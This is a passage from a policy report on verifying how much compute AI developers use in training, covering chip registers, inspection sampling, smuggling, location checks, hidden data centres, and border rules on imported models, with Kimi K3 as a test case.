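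Storage limits and hardware faults also complicate verification. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so the plan is to keep only the copies from the last 100 updates, which total 81 terabytes. Keeping all 100,000 would take 81 petabytes, so challenges to older updates would require an exact replay from a saved checkpoint. Chips also make silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size. An honest developer could therefore fail a check, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell such errors from tampering.

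Counted from June 2026, the 36-month timetable that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would end in mid-2029, well ahead of special-purpose verification chips, which they expect to take six to ten years. But the timetable depends on progress with 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in a chip's own floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done for a full language model. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and they say that failure could force them to redesign the protocol. The word "possible" in their title is best read as meaning that they have a plausible research plan that may not succeed.

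### How frontier models differ from the design

The proposal covers the pre-training of dense models, such as Llama 3.1 405B (2024), in which every token uses all the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 are sparse, so the design would not yet work for either. In a sparse model, the data determines which parts of the model, called experts, process each token, so the developer can't list every calculation in advance. The developer would have to commit to the choice of experts during training and prove that it was correct. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have no detailed cost estimate for this. Their design also assumes 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, whereas DeepSeek trained V3 partly with 8-bit arithmetic.

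Another gap is training that spans several data centres. The verifier needs to monitor every connection between servers, but different companies may control parts of a long-distance network. Even within one building, the device can't detect traffic between chips in the same server.

Reinforcement learning may be the most serious omission for the newest models. To cover it, the developer would also have to prove that the model produced the attempts it trained on and that the grader scored them correctly. The researchers suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks that a simple program can grade.

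They describe all of these as additions to the design. They argue for starting with pre-training on the grounds that it uses more compute than any other stage and every later version of a model builds on it. Pre-training clearly accounted for the most compute in DeepSeek-V3's training, but as developers devote more compute to reinforcement learning, a proof of pre-training will cover a smaller share of the total.

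## How would inspectors check a developer's declaration?

A replay or a zero-knowledge proof checks a developer's claims about a training run, so the developer has to declare the run first. Several laws already require some form of declaration, but none provides for inspectors to visit a data centre and examine the chips. The methods for doing that are mostly proposals.

### What developers have to declare now

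The European Union imposes the most direct duty on developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must also document the compute, the training time and the energy the model consumed, and hand over the documentation on request.

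The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, which lets it compare a declared compute total with the developer's own logs. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary, but testing a finished model reveals little about how much compute went into it. Neither power covers entering a data centre to examine chips. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

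California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state, but they don't have to file a compute total. Each developer determines whether it has passed the threshold. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law, but has no routine way to discover that a company miscounted. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

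An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report the cluster's size and location. About 100,000 H100s have that peak speed, and at 35% utilisation they would perform 10²⁶ operations in 33 days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it.

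Some proposals from 2026 would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, includes this, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested it in November. Evaluators on site could compare the declared total with training logs and cluster schedules during the run. They would be much less likely to learn about a cluster the company rented elsewhere through an intermediary.

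### From a register of chips to an inspection

To check more than a company's own records, inspectors need to know which chips it has. Shavit proposes an international register that starts at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the scale that efficient AI chips require, so monitors could count their output. Each company that handled a chip after that would be responsible for it until the next one took over. The register would list each chip's unique ID with its owner's name, and owners would report any resale or damage. Monitors would investigate if a large batch belonging to one owner were lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

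Suppose the register lists 2,000 Hopper chips under Larch's name. An inspector picks some at random and either visits the data centre or has the servers sent to a neutral site, after Larch removes the storage drives. The inspector first reads each chip's serial number to confirm that it is the right chip and that Larch hasn't secretly resold it. Next, the inspector checks that the hashes of the weight snapshots in the chip's log match the training transcripts Larch has reported, and then looks for signs of tampering.

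This last step matters because, as with attestation, an owner with physical access may be able to defeat the chip's built-in security. But most such attacks damage the chip, and Shavit expects the damage to be very hard to hide from someone holding the chip, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging.

Electricity and purchase records help show whether the declared run accounts for everything the chips did. A data centre draws about one kilowatt per H100, according to figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, so Larch's run should have consumed about 2,400 megawatt-hours in 50 days. If the meter shows the same load for another 150 days, Larch has to explain what the chips were doing. If its suppliers' invoices add up to 3,000 chips, Larch has to show inspectors the other 1,000.

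However, power readings leave a lot of room for error. They show that chips were busy, but not what the chips were computing. To use the readings well, an inspector would have to predict the best utilisation a given run could achieve on a given cluster and the power it would draw, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. If Larch declares 35% utilisation but its run achieved 45%, the run needed only 78% of the declared chip time, and the other 22% could have gone to undeclared work.

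Inspectors will often find something odd that doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, starting with requests for clarification and moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because a single incriminating snapshot is enough. Shavit gives a formula for the number they need:

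s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the desired probability of catching the run.
- H is the size of the run in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the owner has.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day.
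- Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period in days.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and e is about 2.718.

H ÷ aT is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time. Dividing this number by C gives the probability that a randomly chosen chip took part. The expression with e is the probability that the chip took at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the probability that one inspection finds evidence.

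In one of Shavit's cases, the owner has 100,000 H100s and the run takes 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can perform 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the run needs about 114,600 chip-days. Spread over a year, that is 314 chips, or 0.314% of the stock. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of taking at least one in a 30-day monitoring period. Each inspection therefore has a 0.298% chance of catching the run, and inspectors need 771 inspections a year, or about 64 per period, to have a 90% chance of catching it.

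The developer gains almost nothing by changing the pace. If it finished in 30 days, it would need about 3,800 chips, and each inspection would be 12 times as likely to hit one of them. Inspectors would then need about 62 inspections in that month, nearly the same rate as at the slower pace.

By this formula, inspectors need about 2.4 inspections a year for every such run that all the chips together could complete in a year, if they want a 90% chance of detection. They need more inspections if there are more chips or faster ones, and fewer if the runs are larger. The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's estimates of the world's stock of AI chips and of the compute behind Grok 4, the largest known training run. Except in the last row, every chip has the speed of an H100.

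| Chips | Run to catch (FLOP) | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (Shavit's case) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 |
| 1 million (one large developer) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 152 |
| 20.2 million (world) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3,100 |
| 20.2 million (world) | 10²⁵ | 154,000 |
| 10 million, three times as fast (Shavit's forecast for the world) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 232,000 |

A run the size of Grok 4's is so large that three or four inspectors could provide a 90% chance of finding it, if every chip were on the register and kept proper logs. Catching runs near the EU's threshold takes about 50 times as many inspections. (As with weight snapshots in general, the run has to continue for another H after it passes the limit before these odds apply.)

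The last row is the basis for Shavit's estimate that about 232 inspectors could cover the whole world. He assumed that each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, mostly at central sites, and that inspectors wanted a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 active inspectors in 2021. But the world already has twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, which would require about 470 inspectors if all the chips were as fast as he assumed.

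That is still a small organisation, and his assumption that the developer uses every chip at full speed makes the estimate too high. At a more realistic 35% utilisation, a secret run needs almost three times as many chip-days, and the 771 inspections in the first row fall to about 270. But the estimate also leaves out the staff needed to check transcripts and maintain the register, who could easily outnumber the inspectors.

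A government could also spread a run over many companies, with each contributing only a small share of its chips. To detect this, Shavit proposes sampling from all the world's chips as a single pool, which is why the worldwide figures matter.

Inspections rely on the register being complete. If half the chips in a secret run are missing from it, inspectors need twice as many inspections to find the run, and if all of them are missing, inspections can't find it.

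### How many chips are missing

Smuggling provides the best evidence on how chips escape a control system, although nobody knows the total. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Her interviewee, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that such estimates are uncertain because researchers have to guess what share of the smuggling has been discovered. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum, but the total is twice the known amount if half of the smuggling remains hidden and ten times that amount if 90% does.

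Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Epoch AI). Smuggling would explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two countries record trade. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data to trace three likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

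If the 450,000 chips were all as fast as an H100, they would be only about 2% of the world's stock. But a tenth of them, in one cluster at 35% utilisation, could do a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a year. A register that listed 98% of the world's chips could therefore omit enough of them to do one of the largest training runs ever.

A register can also list the right chips under the wrong owner. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after passing to a newly incorporated Singapore owner. Three weeks earlier, the United States had extended its chip controls to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Suppliers sent Megaspeed chips without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper, and it is now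 at the centre of chip smuggling allegations. In December 2026, senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. He did not give a number, and said he hadn't known at the time that the company was diverting chips.

An inspector who matched serial numbers in such a company's data centre might find nothing wrong. To find out who controls the company, the inspector would need ownership and financing records, which are harder to verify than serial numbers.

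### Checking where chips are

Location checks could help keep a register accurate after chips are sold. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends combining location checks with a register. It favours timing signals between a chip and trusted servers, as in the tests on rented GPUs described earlier, and finds that software alone could do this fairly cheaply.

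Feldgoise and two colleagues compared signal timing with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and estimates based on network connections. Only signal timing and physical inspection met their requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. However, they think signal timing has serious limitations and recommend inspections to follow up on what it finds.

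The US Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists several acceptable methods, including periodic on-site audits, signal timing, and certificates from a US-headquartered company that the chips are all accounted for and under its control. The bill cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

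The chip industry objected partly on technical grounds. That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

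On 3 December 2026, the Chip Security Act gained the last approval it needed to be added to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law. The March version of the Act would then give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirements.

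*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone with no legal background, points out that the March text of the Act allows "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. A company could therefore move chips before the auditors came. Audits that weren't random would also undermine Shavit's formula, which assumes that the owner can't predict which chips the inspectors will choose.

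Location checks would fill only part of the gap in the register, even if they worked perfectly. The bill covers exports, so it would leave out chips in American data centres and chips made by Chinese companies. A chip that stops responding gives investigators a lead, but it may have broken down. A chip that stays in its approved data centre can still be used for undeclared training.

### Finding a hidden data centre

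If chips have disappeared from the records, inspectors have to look for the building that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and divided enforcement into three problems: stopping violations in monitored facilities, bringing new chips under control, and detecting hidden capacity. The proposals focus mostly on monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of hidden capacity to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

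They are fairly optimistic about the other two. If monitoring fails in a known facility, an inspectorate can have the facility's power cut off. If tracking new chips fails, governments can halt production, since one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and another, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them. Both remedies would be enormously expensive, and the analysis doesn't cover whether governments would agree to them.

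Hidden facilities are harder to detect because small ones look like ordinary buildings. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each size of facility would need to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% utilisation.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | How it looks from outside | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building | 33 days |
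| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 11 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 9 years |

The boundary at 10,000 comes mainly from one test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility in its sample except four, all smaller than 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

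Electricity records are also of limited use for identifying data centres. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital.

Whether inspectors can enforce a compute limit depends largely on how high it is. Four of the eight proposals set a strict limit, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A facility with 1,000 chips, which could look like a hospital from the air, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month but need 90 years to reach 10²⁷. The low limit would cover more of the dangerous models if inspectors could enforce it, but it is much easier to break in secret.

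These figures assume nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out, though they consider the larger ones difficult to conceal. Production figures give only a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. After subtracting the chips whose owners are known or could probably be traced, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million remain unaccounted for.

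### Several kinds of evidence at once

Baker and colleagues propose to cover such gaps with six "layers" of verification, each based on a different kind of evidence.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Most detailed view of what chips do | Needs very secure chips, perhaps from distrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Some versions work with existing chips | The strongest need new hardware |
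| Power meters and other sensors | Work with existing chips | Probably need separate trusted clusters for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Almost ready to use | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Almost ready to use | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | One state can act alone | Others can't easily check the findings |

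Each layer is meant to address the whole problem, from checking declared runs to finding hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so a system with a 95% chance of catching a violation in a known data centre but a 30% chance of finding a hidden one has only about a 30% chance of catching a cheat overall.

Inspectors would be more likely to find a hidden data centre if they combined several detection methods. Three independent methods that each had a 30% chance of finding it would together have a 66% chance. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a small and secretive operation is harder to detect by almost every method.

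The more people know about a secret training run, the more likely it is that a whistleblower will report it. If 100 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With ten people, it is only 10%. A government that punishes informants would reduce both figures, so Baker and colleagues consider how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression.

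California law already protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Senator Mike Rounds' office announced in *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* that the Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports. The House still has to vote on it. An informant in a warehouse or a server company may be the best way to find chips that no longer respond to location checks.

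Interviews need less preparation than any of the hardware-based checks. Inspectors can ask engineers separately about the same run, then compare their answers with each other and with the logs. Better lie detection might make this more effective, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it. They think the layers of verification that rely on people could provide some assurance soon, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

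### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Most proposals for inspecting AI chips borrow from nuclear safeguards. Chips should be easier to monitor than nuclear material in some respects, because each chip can have its own serial number and very few factories can make them. Baker and colleagues also think inspectors could account for the use of AI chips less intrusively than for the use of most other resources.

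IAEA inspectors can weigh nuclear material, measure its radiation and wipe surfaces for particles that remain long after someone has moved the equipment. But a chip used in a forbidden training run looks the same as one used for weather forecasting, unless it kept a record. Inspectors also learn less from counting chips than from weighing uranium, because chips aren't used up. The same 2,000 chips can do a declared run this month and a secret one the next, so inspectors have to account for the chips' time as well as their number.

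An agreement on AI would also have to require inspections in the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full IAEA safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons, so those two countries accept only the limited inspections they volunteered for. The START treaties, under which American and Russian inspectors checked each other's missiles, are the closer precedent. But those missiles belonged to governments and numbered in the thousands at most, whereas AI chips number in the millions and mostly belong to companies.

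Timing also matters more for AI than for uranium enrichment. If inspectors find a secret enrichment plant, the uranium usually still exists, and a government can be made to give it up. A developer whose secret training run is found 30 days after it ended, as in Shavit's calculation, has had a month to copy the weights.

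## Could a border rule on AI models rest on this evidence?

After a developer finishes a forbidden training run, states can still reduce what it gains by restricting who may buy or use the model. Under a border rule, a state would refuse a model, and services built on it, unless the training met certain conditions. For example, the rule might require that nobody obtained the chips in breach of export controls, or that the run's compute stayed below a treaty limit. The United States and the European Union have both passed laws that resemble part of such a rule, but neither has a complete one.

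### Where a state could enforce it

Model weights enter a country as a download, without passing through customs, and a model hosted abroad never enters at all. Tech Policy Press notes that OpenAI and Anthropic typically keep their frontier models on American servers, so customers in other countries get "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

The law on remote access to models is unsettled. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic removed access for everyone. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether a company has exported anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. A border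 rule would raise the reverse question of whether an American who sends a prompt to a server in Beijing has imported a model.

The Commerce Department could act against Anthropic with a letter and needed no evidence about how the company had trained its models. It has no such power over a Chinese developer like Moonshot, so a US border rule would have to work through intermediaries in the United States.

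| Point of control | What the state could require | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts | Refuse to run the model or anything built on it | Companies with their own chips; small models |
| App stores | Remove apps that use the model | Websites; apps that don't disclose their model |
| Public procurement | Exclude the model from government contracts | All private use |
| Licensed sellers | Sell access only to models with approved records | Free downloads; sellers abroad |

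Cloud hosts are the most promising of these for very large models. Fortune (2026) notes that companies using open models have to rent AI chips through cloud providers to host them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter, its weights would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Few customers own that much hardware. But a host that checks hashes can recognise only exact copies, so it would rely partly on customers' declarations to identify modified versions.

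Services built on a model are harder to identify. The American startup Cursor used Kimi to help build Composer 2, its AI coding agent, and programmers can't tell that from using the product. A rule covering such services would apply to many domestic companies that have never dealt directly with a Chinese developer.

The EU already has some of the necessary powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market and can fine one that refuses. However, it must base these actions on the duties and risks set out in the Act, which don't include the origin of the chips.

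### Made with, but not containing

Environmental negotiators faced a similar problem. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) phases out chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Its Article 4 restricts trade with countries that have not joined, so that factories can't escape the rules by moving there.

Article 4 deals with the chemicals themselves, products that contain them, and products made with them. A cylinder of CFC counts as the chemical, because the Protocol treats a container for transport or storage as part of the substance. A refrigerator with CFC in its cooling circuit is a product that contains it. Members agreed on a list of such products in 1991 and had to ban imports of them from non-members. A circuit board cleaned with a CFC solvent is made with the chemical but doesn't contain it.

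For that last group, Article 4 gave the parties five years to decide whether a ban was feasible, counting from the Protocol's entry into force at the start of 1989. In 1992 they asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to study the question. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, adopted in 1993, they concluded that it was "not feasible to impose a ban or restriction" on these imports "at this stage". They also asked the panel to review the issue at regular intervals.

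The decision gives no technical reasons, but the likely difficulty is that the CFC solvent evaporates and leaves a board that works like one cleaned with something else. An importing country would have needed records from a factory in a country that had not joined the Protocol and had no duty to supply them.

This comparison is weaker for open-weight models, because their weights can carry traces of how they were made. The starting weights of K3 match a Blackwell chip with 152 cores, and anyone with the file can test this. On chip type, an authority today may therefore be better equipped than a customs laboratory was in 1993, but it is no better equipped to determine total compute, because the weights contain no trace of how long the training lasted.

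A more basic difference between CFCs and chips is that CFCs damage the ozone layer whoever uses them, so a ban would have needed only proof of use. Blackwell chips are legal for most companies. The state objects to how a company obtained them, and the weights contain no evidence of that. Unemployment Labs found the same 152-core layout in Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra as in K3, so a rule based on the trace alone would bar both models.

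Another idea in Article 4 might transfer better. Members could trade with a non-member if a meeting of the parties determined that the country was in full compliance and had submitted data to show it. This put the burden of proof on the exporting country, and nobody had to test individual products. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Protocol, so there was no country left for the unresolved ban to apply to. Under a treaty on training compute, members could similarly admit all models from any country that accepted inspections of its data centres, and scrutinise only models from other countries.

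### The 2025 US rule on weights made abroad

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that tied a model's legal status to the chips used to train it. BIS justified the rule's new controls on model weights by the danger that advanced models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks.

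The rule applied to closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. It covered models trained in the United States and weights produced abroad if the data centre used chips under US export controls. BIS (2025) extended it to models that had been further trained or converted to another number format.

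Suppose Larch had trained a closed model on H100s in Norway with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model file would have fallen under US export law even if nobody involved was American. Larch could have sent the file to a German company under an exception, subject to security conditions, but that exception applied only to the United States and 18 other places. Larch would have needed a US licence to send it to a Brazilian company, and BIS would have started from a presumption of denial.

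The BIS export rule was meant to keep powerful models in friendly hands, while a border rule would block unwelcome models from entering. Both depend on the same facts about training, and BIS had to decide who would establish them.

The BIS rule relied mostly on companies to check compliance. A developer classified its own model and could ask BIS to confirm that the training fell below the number of operations that required a licence. A cloud provider that helped a foreign company train a model above that threshold was supposed to treat the job as a warning sign and ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. Operators seeking approval for certain data centres had to describe how they could verify that chips had not left the country, for example by measuring signal times to nearby servers. The rule did not require BIS to identify the chip type from the weights.

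The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model whose training took fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, so a strong open release could free some closed models from control. K3 would have been exempt because anyone can download it, even though a border rule would probably be written for models like it.

BIS abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Its statement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), cited burdensome requirements, harm to American innovation, and the diplomatic harm of treating dozens of countries as second-tier. It didn't mention any difficulty in verifying how a model was trained, so the withdrawal is evidence about the politics of such a rule but little evidence of whether one would work.

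It was also less final than the headline suggested, because BIS only told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to repeal it later. The provision on foreign-made weights was still in BIS's regulations in April 2026. The following month, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect. The control on weights formally ended only with the new rule of 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. For 18 months, the US therefore had an unenforced rule that tied foreign weights to the chips that produced them.

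### Who has to prove what

One design for a border rule would admit every model unless the authority can prove a breach. This suits a ban on a particular type of chip, since one good piece of evidence, such as the traces in open weights, may be enough. It works badly for closed models, where the authority has no file to examine, and for compute limits, where even Epoch AI's best estimates allow for an error of a factor of three. It would also give an uncooperative developer a strong reason to disclose as little as possible.

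Under the other design, every model would be refused unless the seller produced a certificate tied to the hash of the weights. The seller would need an attestation, a replayed transcript or an inspector's report, and the host would check that the file matched the hash. Secrecy would no longer help the developer. But nobody can yet produce a sound certificate for a large training run. The attestation prototype described earlier used one GPU, and a developer whose chips can't sign anything would fail even if it followed the rules.

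A certificate for a file would also need constant updating. Cloud hosts often convert weights to a shorter number format to save memory, which changes the hash. If the conversion is exactly repeatable, an inspector could repeat it on the certified file and compare the results. Fine-tuning changes the hash too, and a distilled model's certificate may leave out the run that trained its teacher. Customers of a hosted model can't compute the hash, so the authority would also need proof that the host was using the certified file to answer their questions.

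The EU's carbon border levy, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, takes a middle course. It charges importers of goods such as steel, cement and aluminium for the carbon dioxide released in making them, starting with goods imported in 2026. Inspectors can't measure these emissions by examining a steel beam, which is the same problem the Montreal parties gave up on. The EU lets importers report the plant's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has checked them. Otherwise it applies a default value, normally the average for that product in the country of origin plus a mark-up.

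Suppose the average is two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the mark-up is 10%. An importer with no verified figure pays for 2.2 tonnes. A plant that emits only 1.4 tonnes has a good reason to pay for a verifier, and the EU never has to prove how much any plant emitted.

Defaults could work similarly for compute. If outsiders estimate a model's training at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of three, the authority could assume the top of the range, 1.8 × 10²⁵. Under a limit of 10²⁵, it would then refuse the model unless the developer opened its logs. A developer that really had used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could use records it already has to show that the model was under the limit.

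A default is much cruder for chips, because their use is either lawful or unlawful and can't be averaged. The authority would have to presume that certain developers had used restricted chips, most obviously because of their nationality. A wrong default would also do more harm than it does in steel, where an efficient plant without a verifier overpays but can still sell its product. A compliant developer without a certificate would lose the whole market. A surcharge on uncertified models, or a deposit that the seller forfeits if a breach is discovered, would be closer to the European scheme than refusing the models entry.

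### False accusations and missed breaches

The choice between these designs depends on error rates, which nobody has measured for a border rule. As a hypothetical example, suppose an authority examines 1,000 models, 50 of which violate the rules. Its test catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant models.

The authority catches 40 of the 50 noncompliant models. It also flags 19 of the 950 compliant ones, so 19 of its 59 accusations, or 32%, are false. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

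| Assumptions | Caught | Missed | Falsely accused | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | 10 | 19 | 32% |
| Only 1% of models broke the rules | 8 | 2 | 20 | 71% |
| 30% of models broke the rules | 240 | 60 | 14 | 6% |
| Developers learn to avoid detection, so the test catches 40% | 20 | 30 | 19 | 49% |
| The test wrongly flags 12% of compliant models | 40 | 10 | 114 | 74% |

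When developers evade the test, it makes fewer correct accusations but wrongly flags compliant developers as often as before, so each accusation is less reliable. Evasion is a realistic worry for the Blackwell traces. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official who expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips from its next model. The traces were still there when DeepSeek released V4 two months later, but DePue had not yet published the method.

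The last row is based on the method's record of 24 right answers out of 24. At 95% confidence, that record is compatible with a true error rate as high as 12%. The doubt is about whether the chip that started a model also trained it, and a refusal under the rule would depend on that.

Suppose instead that the same 1,000 models need certificates. If 60% of compliant developers can get one and 10% of the others get one by fraud, the authority admits only five models that broke the rules but refuses 380 that didn't. Compared with the first row of the table, it blocks five more rule-breaking models and 361 more compliant ones, or about 72 compliant models for each additional rule-breaking one. That might be acceptable if a single rule-breaking model could cause a catastrophe, but it would be very hard to defend if the broken rule only concerned where developers rent chips.

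A flag could instead lead to an audit. If the audit were independent of the first test and had the same error rates, false accusations would fall from 19 to fewer than one, and models caught would fall from 40 to 32. The audit would need the developer's cooperation, so the authority would have to decide what to do if the developer refused.

### What an authority could show about Kimi K3

K3 is a good test because there is more evidence about it than about almost any other model, and it has received more official attention. The table shows how a case against it would stand in late 2026.

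| Question | What an authority could show | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Did Blackwell chips start the model? | Traces that match the GB200 or GB300, reproduced on a real GB200 | A definite exclusion of specially configured AMD chips |
| Did Blackwell chips train it? | The traces, unnamed sources and a US official's statement | Training logs, attestations or a transcript |
| How much compute did it take? | Perhaps 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The number of training tokens; records of reinforcement learning |
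| Where were the chips? | A US claim that they were in Thailand | Site records or location checks |
| Who owned them? | US claims that Moonshot both bought and rented chips | Invoices, rental contracts and ownership records |
| Was this unlawful? | Arguments on both sides | Dates, licences and a settled reading of the law |

The compute figure is calculated from DePue's best estimate of the number of chips, assuming 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 35% utilisation. His wider range of 1,000 to 8,000 chips gives about 5 × 10²⁴ to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range includes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so an authority couldn't establish that K3 passed it. On the same figures, K3 would have used too little compute to fall under the 2025 US rule, even if Moonshot had kept the weights closed.

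Taken together, the evidence that Blackwell chips did the training is fairly good. OODA Loop reports that three people familiar with the matter said Moonshot had used them, which agrees with the traces and with the July statement by Michael Kratsios of the White House. But Moonshot also had an arrangement with Alibaba for 20,000 Hopper chips, according to The Next Web, and the location of those chips is unclear. The public record doesn't show how Moonshot divided the work between the two kinds of chip.

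Whether Moonshot owned or rented the chips matters more legally than which type it used. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* says the US government accuses Moonshot of both buying Blackwell systems and renting time on foreign clouds. Shipping Blackwell servers to Moonshot without a licence would have broken US export law, but renting the chips to it from a Thai data centre may not have.

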